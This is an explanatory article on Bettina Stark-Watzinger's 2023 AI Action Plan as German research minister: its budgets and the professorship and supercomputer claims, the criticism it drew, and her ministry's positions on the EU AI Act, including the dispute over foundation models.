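# Bettina Stark-Watzinger's AI Action Plan and stance on the EU AI Act

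## Who is Bettina Stark-Watzinger, and what could a research minister decide about AI?

Bettina Stark-Watzinger (born 1968 in Frankfurt) is a German economist and a politician of the Free Democratic Party (FDP), the smallest and most pro-market of the three parties that governed Germany under Chancellor Olaf Scholz. She was Federal Minister of Education and Research from 8 December 2021 until the coalition broke up in November 2024. ChatGPT was released during her term, which also covered most of the negotiation over the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. She responded to ChatGPT with an AI Action Plan for her ministry, and she wanted the AI Act to leave more room for innovation. She had the power to fund AI research, but other ministers led on Germany's position on the AI Act.

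Stark-Watzinger studied economics in Mainz and Frankfurt, trained at BHF Bank and worked in finance in London in the late 1990s. She then moved into research management, and from 2008 to 2017 she was a managing director at SAFE, a financial research institute at Goethe University Frankfurt. She joined the FDP in 2004, became its secretary general in the state of Hesse in 2015 and entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 2017. She chaired its finance committee until January 2020, then served on the budget committee as her parliamentary group's rapporteur for the research ministry's budget, so she knew the ministry's accounts before she ran it. When she joined the party's federal presidium, she chose digital education as one of her subjects, alongside economic and fiscal policy, and said there was a great deal of catching up to do, according to *FDP wählt neues Team*. She became chair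 of the Hesse party in 2021.

In April 2023, while minister, she also became one of the FDP's three deputy leaders. In June 2024 the broadcaster NDR revealed that her ministry had asked for a review of whether it could withdraw funding from academics who had signed an open letter criticising how Freie Universität Berlin treated students at a pro-Palestinian protest camp. She responded by asking Scholz to retire Sabine Döring, the state secretary who had handled the matter. After the coalition ended, the FDP failed to re-enter the Bundestag at the 2025 election, and she left parliament. The party called the result a bitter defeat in its *Geschäftsbericht der Freien Demokraten* (2025). By December 2025 Thorsten Lieb was signing as state chairman in FDP Hessen's *frei.hessen* (2025). In 2026 Stark-Watzinger joined Focused Energy, a US-German nuclear fusion start-up, as a senior strategic adviser.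 The speaker page of a founders' festival, Bits & Pretzels' *Bettina Stark-Watzinger*, gives her title as Chief Corporate Affairs Officer. As minister, she had announced an extra €370 million for fusion research in September 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany coordinates fusion R&D efforts*.

### What the ministry could pay for

In *Rede zur Zukunftsstrategie Forschung und Innovation*, a speech to the Bundestag on 1 March, Stark-Watzinger (2023) called her ministry an enabler and a "Chancenministerium", a ministry of opportunities. Her top priorities in the government's research strategy were openness to technology and transfer, the step from research to products and services. She reasoned that a country with more technical options is more likely to reach its goals, and she said Germans often find transfer hard. She also argued that Europe must be able to master key technologies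 itself, and pointed to the dependencies that Russia's attack on Ukraine had exposed.

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) pursued such aims mainly with grants. The ministry's overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists six competence centres at the core of German AI research. Five are at universities and have had permanent funding since July 2022, with up to €50 million a year from the federal government. The sixth, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), receives up to €11 million a year for projects. The ministry also set up four service centres that give researchers and companies access to computing power, and it paid for graduate schools, junior research groups and a free online learning platform called AI Campus.

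Any group in the Bundestag can put written questions to the government. One ministry answers for the whole cabinet, and parliament publishes the exchange. In autumn 2023, the conservative opposition (CDU/CSU) used this procedure to ask about Stark-Watzinger's plan. The BMBF's answers are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Veröffentlichung, Umsetzung und Einordnung des Künstliche Intelligenz Aktionsplans* (2023). According to these answers, the ministry spent €17.4 million on AI in 2017 and €120.2 million in 2021, nearly all of it before she took office. The BMBF spent about €0.71 million a year on each AI professorship of the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which recruits researchers from abroad, and about €0.12 million on each one in its programme for younger academics.

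The BMBF needed partners for the largest machines, so it expanded the national supercomputing centres in Jülich, Munich and Stuttgart jointly with their host states, North Rhine-Westphalia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg. JUPITER, which the government described as Europe's first exascale computer (one capable of a billion billion operations a second), was on order for Jülich when the ministry wrote its answers.

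Stark-Watzinger had much less power over education than her title of federal minister of education and research suggests, because Germany's sixteen states run the schools, employ most of the teachers and set the curricula. A federal minister who wanted to shape how pupils use AI could commission research, support training for teachers and offer money for joint programmes. In its answers to the opposition, the BMBF said that for 2023 and 2024 it planned fact sheets on AI in schools, online events where researchers would discuss them with people who work with schools, and short policy briefs for education officials. Universities were easier to reach, and a joint federal and state programme to establish AI in higher education supported 81 of them, according to the BMBF.

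Enforcement of the AI Act is divided in the same way. The cabinet adopted the German implementing bill on 10 February 2026, more than a year after Stark-Watzinger left office. The bill makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the central supervisor, but education is among the fields that stay with the authorities of the sixteen states, according to *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), a summary that Germany's AI industry association, KI Bundesverband, sent its members.

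Much of the federal money for AI came from a programme that predated her term. On 15 November 2018, Angela Merkel's government adopted its Artificial Intelligence Strategy, with the BMBF as one of the lead ministries. The strategy covered twelve fields of action and aimed to strengthen German research, spread the use of AI, and make responsible development for the public good the trademark of AI "made in Europe". The federal budgets for 2019 to 2021 set aside €500 million a year for it, and the 2020 stimulus package added €2 billion. An update on 2 December 2020 added themes including the pandemic, climate protection and international networks.

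That made a total of €3.5 billion, available until 2025. The BMBF told the Bundestag that by October 2023 the government had spent €1.57 billion and committed another €1.25 billion to specific projects, which left just under €0.7 billion uncommitted. The Action Plan put the ministry's own share of the dedicated money at just over a third (BMBF, 2023). Stark-Watzinger wrote in her foreword that the plan set new priorities in her ministry's areas of responsibility and was not a new AI strategy. A new strategy for the whole government would have required the other ministries.

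### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act takes a risk-based approach, which means that more dangerous uses of AI bring stricter duties for companies. The law bans the most dangerous uses. *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024), a guide from the German AI expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, gives real-time biometric surveillance in public spaces as an example, although the final law allows the police some exceptions. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that marks exams or sorts job applicants, must meet safety requirements before they may put them on the EU market. Lighter transparency rules require, for instance, that people who publish deepfakes disclose them as such. These tiers impose no new duties on most other software, such as spam filters.

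Three institutions had to agree on the text. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council, which is made up of member state governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. Germany voted in favour and attached its own statement. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with a version that went further in several places, and negotiations between the institutions began immediately afterwards, as left-wing members noted in the Bundestag's *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung*.

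Such closing negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission are called a trilogue. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, represents all the national governments, and they do not take part individually. The German government could therefore act only through the Council, where the member states discussed possible compromises, often at short notice, and adjusted their positions as the talks progressed. It described the procedure this way in autumn 2023, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*.

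The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023. The industry association KI Bundesverband welcomed it on 10 December in *EU AI Act* (2023), but pointed out that much technical work and the formal votes were still to come. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024 (KI Bundesverband, *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union*, 2024). The regulation entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages after that.

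### Who spoke for Germany

The BMBF did not lead Germany's negotiations on the AI Act. Under an organisational decree that Scholz issued on 8 December 2021, the day Stark-Watzinger took office, the economy ministry under Robert Habeck (Greens) and the justice ministry under Marco Buschmann (FDP) led them jointly. The digital ministry under Volker Wissing (FDP) was responsible for presenting the agreed German position in the Council of telecommunications ministers, which dealt with the draft. The opposition described this arrangement in its questions in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), and the government replied that the economy and justice ministries still shared the lead, now also for implementing the law.

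In a Bundestag motion, opposition members complained that two ministries officially shared the lead while a third was supposed to negotiate in Brussels, and they took this as a sign of how divided the coalition was on AI. Another Bundestag paper records a demand that the "lead" ministries, which it lists as economy, justice and digital, agree on one innovation-friendly line for the trilogue. The two documents differ slightly on which ministries were in the lead, but the research ministry is on neither list.

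A minister without the formal lead could still cause delay, because Germany needed an agreed position before it could vote yes. Wissing, for example, opposed the trilogue compromise until the end of January 2024. The government could agree to approve it only when he gave way, a few days before the member states' ambassadors were due to vote. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported that the economy and justice ministries announced the decision.

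The BMBF's work on the AI Act is known only in general terms. When the opposition in the Bundestag asked what it was doing for innovation-friendly regulation, the ministry replied that it regularly brought its position into the government's internal coordination on the AI Act and on other international AI talks, including the Council of Europe's AI convention and the G7's Hiroshima process. The reply lists no amendments or meetings. The BMBF also declined to list Stark-Watzinger's appointments with the AI industry, saying it had no duty to record them all and had not done so. It is therefore hard for outsiders to trace a particular clause in Germany's position back to her ministry.

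To change the AI Act, Stark-Watzinger first had to persuade her cabinet colleagues. The government then had to find allies among the other member states, and the Spanish presidency had to defend the change against Parliament. Belonging to the same party as Buschmann and Wissing may have helped her with the first step, but it gave her no say over the other two.

The responsibilities have since shifted. In March 2026, Wildberger presented the implementing law to the Bundestag as head of a new ministry for digital affairs and the modernisation of the state (Wildberger, 2026, *Rede zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*).

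### ChatGPT changes the subject

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and a million people registered within five days. The Commission had published its draft of the AI Act nineteen months earlier, and the Council agreed its position on the draft less than a week after ChatGPT's release.

ChatGPT runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Such models fit awkwardly into a law that sorts AI by use, because the same model can draft a birthday speech or help sort job applicants, and its developer cannot know every use in advance. The Council had tried to cover such systems as general-purpose AI, while Parliament wrote a separate article on foundation models. The government pointed out in its answer in the Deutscher Bundestag that the two terms overlap and that neither is a synonym for generative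 AI, which produces text, images or sound. The final law uses the term general-purpose AI models and grades the duties that apply to them by computing power. German politicians were also worried about industry. According to figures that the opposition cited in the Deutscher Bundestag, about 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and another 15 per cent from China.

The BMBF was less impressed by ChatGPT's technology than the public was. It considered ChatGPT a milestone chiefly because anyone could use it, for almost anything, and knew that they were dealing with AI. Research, it maintained, already offered considerably more powerful results. The ministry also wrote that generative systems rely heavily on statistical methods and do not work with "genuine" AI methods. This distinction is odd, because machine learning is largely statistical and two of the ministry's own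 AI competence centres have machine learning in their names.

In the foreword to the Action Plan, Stark-Watzinger wrote that generative AI had created a "new dimension" for AI policy as well as for individual users, and that it was developing too fast for the usual political cycles of strategy and attention.

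## What did the AI Action Plan of 2023 promise, and what came of it?

Stark-Watzinger presented her AI Action Plan on 23 August 2023, but at first the public saw only a short summary. Her ministry, the BMBF, published the full text on 7 November. When the opposition asked why she had not published the full plan when she announced it, the ministry answered that it had wanted to discuss its ideas early with the people and organisations concerned, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. It held two more expert meetings in September and October.

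The full plan has eleven fields of action. Four cover the research base, new research topics, computing and data, and skills. Another four cover the use of AI in business, health care, science and society, and education. The last three cover European cooperation, public debate and regulation. For each field, the BMBF described where Germany stood, what it wanted to achieve and what it would contribute. It counted 50 measures that were already running and promised at least 20 new ones.

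The new measures included research groups led by women, foundation models for climate and environmental science, and a research network for AI inspired by neurobiology. In September 2023, the ministry had already published the funding rules for the women-led groups and for a programme on flexible, robust and efficient machine learning. But by November it had not set a budget or starting date for the neurobiology network.

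### Good research, few products

The ministry began by contrasting Germany's strength in AI research with its weaker position in AI business. Germany regularly ranked among the top five or six countries in AI publications, citations and open-source software, although China, the United States and India were growing much faster. The ministry counted 245 German AI start-ups founded between 2013 and 2022, which put Germany ninth, compared with 1,337 in China and 4,643 in the United States. Private investment in AI in Germany was $2.35 billion in 2022, about half the British figure and a twentieth of the American one.

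The digital industry association Bitkom (2023) surveyed 605 German companies with at least 20 employees and found that only 15 per cent used AI. While 24 per cent placed Germany in the world's leading group for AI research, only 2 per cent considered it the leading AI nation. Bitkom's managing director, Bernhard Rohleder, said the transfer of findings from science to business was perhaps the country's greatest weakness.

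The ministry believed that ChatGPT dominated the debate because people could try out something useful, and that comparable German and European systems often went unnoticed and too rarely made money. It named Celonis, Aleph Alpha and DeepL as exceptions. It also saw research institutions as a base to build on, since more than 40 per cent of German AI start-ups had come out of them, compared with 2.4 per cent of all German start-ups.

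The plan then turned to technological sovereignty, the ability to develop and use a technology on one's own terms. Stark-Watzinger wrote in her foreword that regulation or bans alone would not help, and that Germany had to be able to develop and deploy AI systems according to its own ideas. The ministry reasoned that a country that mainly tries to slow AI down misses the benefits and gives up the ability to shape the technology in its own interest. It compared AI to electricity and expected access to AI tools, skills and computing power to become a basic public service, as fast internet already was.

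The plan was to look for niches where Germany was already strong, such as networked factories, biotechnology and energy technology, and for openings in business software and open-source models, rather than copy the United States or China. The aim was to avoid both leaving the field to a few technology companies and AI-driven state surveillance. Stark-Watzinger also hoped trustworthiness would help sell German AI, which she described as explainable, trustworthy and transparent. "That's a competitive advantage," she said (The Next Web, 2023).

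The case for building AI as well as regulating it had support beyond the coalition. Thomas Jarzombek, who spoke for the CDU/CSU in the Bundestag's research committee, also feared that Germany was becoming dependent on yet another foreign technology. The dispute was over how to do it. Much of the gap the ministry described lay in private capital and in companies' willingness to adopt AI. A research ministry could pay for laboratories, computers and training, but the plan left the shortage of venture capital to other parts of the government.

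### Aims that are hard to check

A few of the aims were specific. Germany was to overtake Britain and lead Europe in AI publications. It ranked between fifth and seventh in the world in AI patents, and was to double its number and catch up with Japan and South Korea. The ministry wanted women to make up at least half of the young researchers it supported between a degree and a professorship, and AI researchers to become one of the ten largest user groups on German and European supercomputers.

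None of these aims had a deadline. Bitkom worried most about the low share of companies using AI, but the ministry set no numerical target for it. The ministry wanted a "substantial" increase, so almost any rise above 15 per cent could count as success. It also wanted more start-ups to emerge from research but did not say how many.

Under the plan, the six AI competence centres were to become Europe's leading institutions for AI research. The plan listed €61 million a year for this aim, which equals the sum of the centres' existing funding ceilings. The ministry set the centres a higher goal, apparently without raising their funding.

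### Did the ministry have €1.6 billion?

Stark-Watzinger's most prominent promise was that the BMBF would invest more than €1.6 billion in AI during the legislative term, which began in autumn 2021. The ministry supported the figure with a table of its annual AI budget.

| Year | AI budget of the BMBF (€ million) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 17.4 | spent |
| 2018 | 20.5 | spent |
| 2019 | 41.9 | spent |
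| 2020 | 85.7 | spent |
| 2021 | 120.2 | spent |
| 2022 | 280.4 | spent |
| 2023 | 427.2 | planned |
| 2024 | 483.3 | planned |

The last three years add up to about €1.19 billion. In questions published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the CDU/CSU asked about the gap of some €400 million between this sum and the €1.6 billion. The government explained that the larger figure also included money already tied to specific projects, as well as the commitments that the draft budget for 2024 would allow. Such commitments let a ministry promise grants now and pay them in later years. The government added that everything depended on the money being available, and that it could not yet give details for 2025. The €1.6 billion described as investment therefore included promises as well as payments.

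The steep rise in the table also calls for caution, because the ministry changed what it counted. Until 2022 it reported only its share of the extra money from the AI Strategy. For the Action Plan it also counted projects with a clear connection to AI that it financed from other sources. The government conceded that the figures for 2022 and those for 2023 onwards were therefore only partly comparable. It did not say how much of the increase was new money and how much came from the wider definition.

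Nearly half of the money planned for 2024, €232.8 million of €483.3 million, came from the stimulus package that the previous government, under Merkel, had adopted in 2020. Little of the 2024 budget seems to have been available for new projects. The CDU/CSU asked the ministry how much each budget line had available for new AI projects that year. For most lines, the ministry had planned no new projects so far. It named amounts for three lines, totalling about €15 million, and was preparing another round of biodiversity projects without a stated budget.

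The list of projects attached to the answers also includes many that began before the plan. Its largest items include €106.6 million for the Humboldt professorships in AI, which runs from 2019 to 2031, and €42.3 million for graduate schools, which began in 2021. Dozens of university teaching projects started in December 2021, the month Stark-Watzinger took office. A few projects on the list were new, including one on creative writing with AI in schools and museums that was due to begin in January 2024.

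### The 150 professorships

The August 2023 summary listed 150 additional AI professorships among its new features, and many readers took this as an announcement. Science|Business' *Germany promises huge boost in artificial intelligence research funding and European coordination* (2023) reported "150 new professorships", and The Next Web described them as 150 new university laboratories. The CDU/CSU asked where the posts would be, when they would be filled and who would pay for them.

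The 150 AI professorships already existed. The ministry said it had helped to create all of them since the AI Strategy of 2018, through several programmes. Its new aim was for the professors to strengthen the supply of skilled workers by teaching more AI and passing knowledge on to companies. In the full plan of November, the ministry listed the posts among the resources it wanted to use and strengthen. Mario Brandenburg, a parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, later told the research committee that Germany had raised an earlier target of 100 professorships to 150.

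The number was real but misleading as a promise for the future. The most expensive part of the programme was also behind schedule. According to another Bundestag paper, the Humboldt Foundation had not yet filled all of the up to 30 AI professorships planned by 2024 (Deutscher Bundestag). The ministry's own figures are consistent with this complaint. It expected to spend €12.5 million on these posts in 2023, enough for 17 or 18 professors at its average cost per post.

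### Supercomputers, start-ups and data

Computing power was a practical obstacle to the sovereignty the plan called for. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies own most of that capacity. The BMBF wrote that data centres were becoming essential facilities, which the state should partly provide as a basic service. Germany had the third-largest number of machines on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers but ranked only sixth in total performance.

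The most important supercomputer in the plan was JUPITER in Jülich, which the ministry expected to start in the last quarter of 2024. New machines in Munich and Stuttgart were to follow in 2026 and 2027. The Action Plan did not create these three projects, which belonged to the joint programme with the host states that had been running since 2017. The plan promised to make the machines more useful for AI and to give start-ups and smaller companies better access to computing power, partly through the AI service centres. At the European level, the government was discussing a further service centre and a software project to make supercomputers easier for AI researchers to use.

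Brandenburg described the idea to the research committee on 29 November 2023, as recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023). He argued that Germany had computing capacity but might not be distributing it well. Start-ups, he said, should be able to test early models on public machines so that they would not have to turn to the large American cloud companies. EU state aid rules, which restrict how far governments may subsidise companies, limited this access to the period before a start-up had a commercial product. A start-up would therefore still need to find computing power elsewhere once it began to sell its product.

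In August, KI Bundesverband (2023), which represents about 400 AI companies, welcomed the plan to open computing infrastructure to smaller firms. After reading the full text, KI Bundesverband (2023) was disappointed. It had wanted large data centres dedicated to AI, but found only extensions of existing supercomputing centres, with no firm funding. It also objected that the plan did not address the slow procedure by which researchers and companies apply for computing time. This was a fair objection, because a start-up that must wait for computing time gains little from a faster machine. The Bundestag paper that criticised the unfilled professorships also criticised a cut in the budget line for AI computing infrastructure, from €24 million to €18 million.

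The ministry also promised a research data law to make it easier for researchers to find, use and link data. It had consulted on the law in early 2023, and Jarzombek complained in November that little had been heard of it since. Brandenburg blamed the delay on the number of other rules the law had to fit with, including a health data law and the EU's Data Act, and announced an outline for early 2024.

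### "Hot air" or a good step forward?

The coalition parties liked the plan. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT* (2023), Holger Mann of the Social Democrats praised it for backing its goals with concrete measures and describing opportunities and risks realistically. In the committee, he pointed to the growing budget as proof that AI was a priority. Anna Christmann of the Greens welcomed the shift from general strategy to action but urged the ministry not to neglect basic research. Stephan Seiter of the FDP stressed that smaller companies struggled to access computing power.

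Jarzombek called the government's series of action plans a simulation of government work and this one hot air, and he quoted a headline from the news service Research.Table that described it as a list of old projects. If the real novelty was a new funding programme for generative AI, he said, the committee should discuss that programme without exaggerating its importance. He contrasted the plan with the retail company Schwarz Group's €2 billion investment in AI in Heilbronn, and said the good news about German AI had nothing to do with the government.

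The professorships and the supercomputers support his point about the age of the projects. Brandenburg defended the plan in more modest terms than the plan itself had used. He explained that the ministry had looked for gaps it could close quickly by itself. Its earlier AI programmes had dealt with older techniques such as recommendation systems, and the new one covered the robustness of generative AI. That is a sensible use of a research budget, but it falls far short of the ministry's stated goal of a leading position in a world "powered by AI".

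Christmann told the CDU/CSU that the previous government, which it had led, had announced €5 billion for AI and spent little more than €1 billion. KI Bundesverband had made a similar complaint in August, when it put spending on the AI Strategy at €1.28 billion by May 2023. It argued that Germany lacked implementation more than strategy papers. Bitkom agreed, and added that politicians were promoting AI while obstructing it with restrictive data rules.

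Both associations also raised a problem that Stark-Watzinger could not solve alone. Bitkom asked how her plan fitted into the government's overall AI policy. KI Bundesverband wanted a strategy for all ministries and feared that they would otherwise spread the money thinly over many small projects. It had also expected a detailed budget after waiting ten weeks, and without one it suspected that the BMBF was counting projects only loosely connected to AI. This suspicion has some basis. The plan included the national research data infrastructure, but the BMBF could not say how much of that budget went to AI, because the 27 consortia it funded there also worked on many other questions.

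Petra Sitte of the Left Party asked the committee's last question, which was how much the ministry intended to invest in 2024 and 2025. In the closing reply, Brandenburg discussed the AI Act, the data law, private capital and education, but gave no figures.

### What Germany had to show for it later

Chancellor Friedrich Merz inaugurated JUPITER in September 2025, about eight months after the end of the planned quarter and ten months after Stark-Watzinger had left office. The coalition broke up before the Bundestag had passed a research data law.

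The share of companies using AI rose from 15 per cent to 36 per cent by 2025, according to surveys in the same series. This was the substantial increase the ministry had asked for, but it is hard to credit the plan with much of it, because AI use spread in many countries in those years and companies could subscribe to a chatbot without a research grant.

Payment records are available for one of the plan's measures, the programme for AI in higher education. The federal government and the states had set aside €33 million a year for 2022 to 2024. The government paid out €37.3 million in 2022, partly to cover needs postponed from 2021, but only €24.2 million in 2023 and €10.7 million in 2024 by mid-August (Deutscher Bundestag). The universities were thus drawing the money more slowly than planned, a weakness critics had also found in the AI Strategy as a whole.

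The ministry's successor, the BMFTR, has formally kept the plan. *AI Action Plan* (2026), an entry that Germany's contact point added to the OECD's database of AI policies in June 2026, lists it as active. The entry repeats the figures of 50 existing measures, 20 new ones and €1.6 billion, and still describes 2021 to 2025 as the current legislative period, but it gives no results. In 2023 the CDU/CSU had asked whether the ministry would evaluate the plan, and the BMBF had replied only that it regularly reported on its AI measures and evaluated its funding programmes. According to the OECD entry, nobody had evaluated the plan itself by June 2026.

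## What did she want from the EU AI Act?

Stark-Watzinger supported the AI Act's basic design and wanted the law to place few burdens on researchers and small companies. Her ministry set out its demands in chapter 4.3 of the Action Plan, while the trilogue was still going on. The final law met most of them, at least on paper. On foundation models, the hardest question of autumn 2023, the ministry backed a German, French and Italian proposal that failed.

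### Regulate the use of AI and leave research alone

The BMBF welcomed the risk-based approach in principle. It called for identifying and studying the risks of AI and wrote that regulation was part of the answer. It expected Germans to accept AI only if the law could control harmful or unethical effects. It also feared that too many rules would keep people from using AI at all, and that Germany would fall behind "more carefree" countries.

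The ministry had four aims for the rest of the negotiation:

- The law should regulate the use of AI in a balanced way and make special rules for research.
- Its requirements should respect what is technically possible.
- Technical standards should rest on research, and scientists should help to write them and work closely with the bodies that test and certify AI.
- Small and medium-sized companies and start-ups, including social ones, should still be able to research and innovate.

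The second aim rests on an argument from an earlier chapter of the plan. The draft law required high-risk AI to be transparent, robust, reliable and verifiable. Before a company can comply, engineers have to find technical ways to achieve these qualities, and standards bodies have to agree on how to measure them. If nobody knows how to meet a requirement, nobody can lawfully sell the product, so the requirement is in effect a ban. The ministry added that excessive paperwork could have a similar effect.

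If the law required a complete explanation of every decision by software that sorts job applicants, and no known method could supply one, the software would disappear from the market. That might not be a bad outcome, because perhaps an employer should not use a system that nobody can check. The ministry's argument shows that legislators should know when a requirement amounts to a ban, but not that the ban would be wrong. The ministry did not say which requirement in the draft it considered impossible to meet.

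The ministry wrote this in a plan that Stark-Watzinger published and promoted. Her own statements on the AI Act are fewer and more general.

### "First understand the technology, then regulate"

The idea behind chapter 4.3 predates the plan. On 23 January 2023 the FDP's presidium, which included Stark-Watzinger, called for a legal principle of "technology freedom". The resolution, *Technologieoffen in die Zukunft* (2023), dealt mostly with nuclear fusion, gas, synthetic fuels and gene editing. On AI, the party wanted innovation-friendly regulation that would not have a "prohibitive effect" and would let a market develop on the basis of European values. It put transparency for users first and asked for spaces where companies could test new technology under real conditions.

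Stark-Watzinger presented the resolution to the press the same day. She said that regulation must not prevent AI from reaching the market and being used, and summed up her approach as "first understand the technology, then regulate", according to the FDP's *DJIR-SARAI/STARK-WATZINGER-Statement* (2023).

This is a reasonable rule for a new law, but it came late for the AI Act. The Commission's draft was 21 months old by then, and the Council had adopted its position, with Germany's vote, seven weeks earlier. The rule is also hard to apply to large language models, because even their developers cannot fully explain how the models arrive at their answers. Legislators who waited for a full explanation might wait years while companies sold the models to millions of people. Stark-Watzinger did not ask for the negotiations to stop, so she probably meant that the rules should follow the evidence,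 as the Action Plan also put it.

In the Bundesregierung's podcast episode *Folge 62 Aus Regierungskreisen* (2023), she counted ethical standards among Germany's advantages, in line with her view that trustworthiness was a selling point. The FDP reported that at its party congress in April 2024 she proposed that officials assessing the effects of any new law should also apply an "innovation principle" and examine the law's opportunities.

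She gave her clearest public judgment on the AI Act on 23 January 2024, exactly a year after the party resolution, in a keynote at a Brussels workshop to which her ministry had invited European researchers and officials. According to the FDP's *EU in die KI-Spitzenposition bringen* (2024), she said that the world's first AI law came from Europe and called it an important success for transparency, safety and reliability. She also warned that Europe's vision for AI must not end in rulebooks. She asked for clear, unbureaucratic rules that effectively prevent misuse, and for research to be free from unnecessary constraints.

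Her tone had changed since 2023. In Berlin she had talked about regulation mainly as something that might keep AI off the market, while in Brussels she called it a foundation of responsibility and values. The audience may explain part of the difference, but negotiators had also reached a deal in December, and she could no longer influence the main text.

### Who should answer for a foundation model?

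The most heated dispute was over who should carry the duties when one company builds a foundation model and many others build products on it. Muller's *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), written for a Bundestag hearing that May, described proposals ranging from excluding general-purpose AI from the law entirely to giving it a status of its own.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the Act would have placed duties on developers of foundation models. They would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the training data, test the model, document it for companies that build on it, and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative AI would also have had to disclose their use of copyrighted training material. These duties would have applied regardless of the model's size.

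In August 2023 the German government was still undecided on much of this. In the economy ministry's reply to the Bundestag, the government rejected a blanket high-risk label for generative AI because people use such systems in very different fields. It wanted proportionate duties that companies along the supply chain could meet and that would not make European developers delay their projects. The ministries had not yet agreed on a position on copyright transparency.

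In a joint paper in November, Germany, France and Italy proposed that the AI Act regulate applications, with "mandatory self-regulation" for the models behind them. Developers would commit to codes of conduct and publish model cards, short documents that describe what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

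The three governments had an industrial motive. Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg and Mistral in Paris were trying to compete with far richer American companies, and testing and documentation costs are harder for small developers to bear than for large ones. Bitkom, which supported the proposal, argued that a model's size does not show how dangerous it is, and that a developer cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of every application that others build. It also warned that strict rules could drive AI companies and experts out of Europe.

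Critics answered that if developers escaped the duties, they would fall on the next company in the chain, perhaps a small software firm that licenses a model for use in hiring. That firm would have to meet the high-risk requirements without having seen the training data or being able to fix the model. Table.Media reported that Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation for foundation models and argued that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies.

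The other objection concerned enforcement. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said at a briefing by the Science Media Center Germany (2023) that he had opposed self-regulation from the start. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who took Twitter out of a voluntary arrangement when he no longer wanted to take part. The authorities then cannot hold the company to its promises.

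Bitkom was right that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. But some risks, such as poor training data or weak protection against attackers, are in the model before anyone applies it, and only the developer is well placed to deal with them. A small developer might struggle with Parliament's full list of duties, but that is a stronger reason to shorten the list for small developers than to leave all developers, including the largest American ones, without enforceable duties.

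Stark-Watzinger's ministry supported the government's position. Brandenburg told the Bundestag research committee in November 2023 that the ministry fully agreed with the three-country paper and that regulating the underlying models made no sense. He also criticized using size as a criterion, saying that a megabyte was once a lot and that legislation is slow. He preferred a practical decision to a quick one. The position had support outside the FDP. Anna Christmann of the Greens told the same meeting that Germany was right to regulate applications by their risk and not the development of models.

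Stark-Watzinger is not known to have commented publicly on the paper. Its position is the German government's, and Brandenburg committed her ministry to it. The position fits well with her wish to regulate the use of AI instead of research. But a foundation model sold to companies is a product rather than research, so someone could share her view without agreeing with the paper.

The negotiators settled the matter in December. Hacker thought the compromise probably followed a proposal the Spanish presidency had made on 28 November, and he concluded that the three countries had failed to prevent binding rules. Bloomberg (2024) reported that developers of general-purpose AI would have to be transparent about it and would face further duties if it posed a "systemic risk".

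### Germany's late approval

The December deal still needed the member states' approval, and for most of January 2024 it was uncertain whether Germany would vote for it. The resistance came from the FDP, whose concerns went beyond industry. Svenja Hahn, who followed the law for the liberals in the European Parliament, objected above all to the compromise on biometric recognition in public spaces, according to Table.Media. She thought the law gave too little protection from state surveillance.

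The AI industry, on whose behalf Wissing was asking for changes, grew nervous. In a statement of 26 January, KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised parts of the text, particularly its definition of AI, but asked whether the Act's failure would do more damage. It doubted that a political signal was worth the months of uncertainty that the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could bring for companies. A day later appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI, warned that a German abstention could set off a domino effect among other countries.

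Wissing gave way on 30 January. He said he had campaigned "until the very end" for more innovation-friendly rules, and promised to use all the room the law left to avoid double regulation, Bloomberg reported. On 2 February the member states approved the law unanimously, according to the economy ministry (BMWK, 2024).

Stark-Watzinger had praised the law in Brussels a week before Wissing dropped his opposition. The evidence that the two FDP ministers disagreed is thin, since she may have praised the law and still wanted changes to it. She does not seem to have said in public how Germany should vote, and no statement by her on the approval itself is known.

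### What the final law gave her

Researchers got their exemption in Article 2 of the AI Act, which excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The article also exempts research, testing and development on any AI before it goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions.

This was the BMBF's most specific demand, and it was fairly easy to win because no major party to the negotiation opposed it. The ministry had declared its support for Parliament's position, the Council's December 2022 text already exempted scientific research, and the German government had welcomed the idea in its August reply.

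The main objection came from the Left Party's Petra Sitte, who argued in the research committee that companies could use joint projects with universities to escape regulation, and that other scientists might be unable to check results produced with unregulated AI. Her parliamentary group had also asked how the exemption would apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had described as a research prototype while offering it to the public. The government answered that it might later examine whether to limit the exemption to non-commercial use. Brandenburg responded to the concern about checking results by pointing to the ministry's funding for explainable AI.

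The final wording deals with much of this objection, because a company that puts a chatbot on the market cannot rely on the exemption by calling it research. But if university scientists build a medical AI for research and then found a company to sell it, the full requirements apply from the moment of sale, and the founders may have to reconstruct documentation that nobody kept. Stark-Watzinger wanted more start-ups to come out of research, and for them the exemption may only postpone the work of complying.

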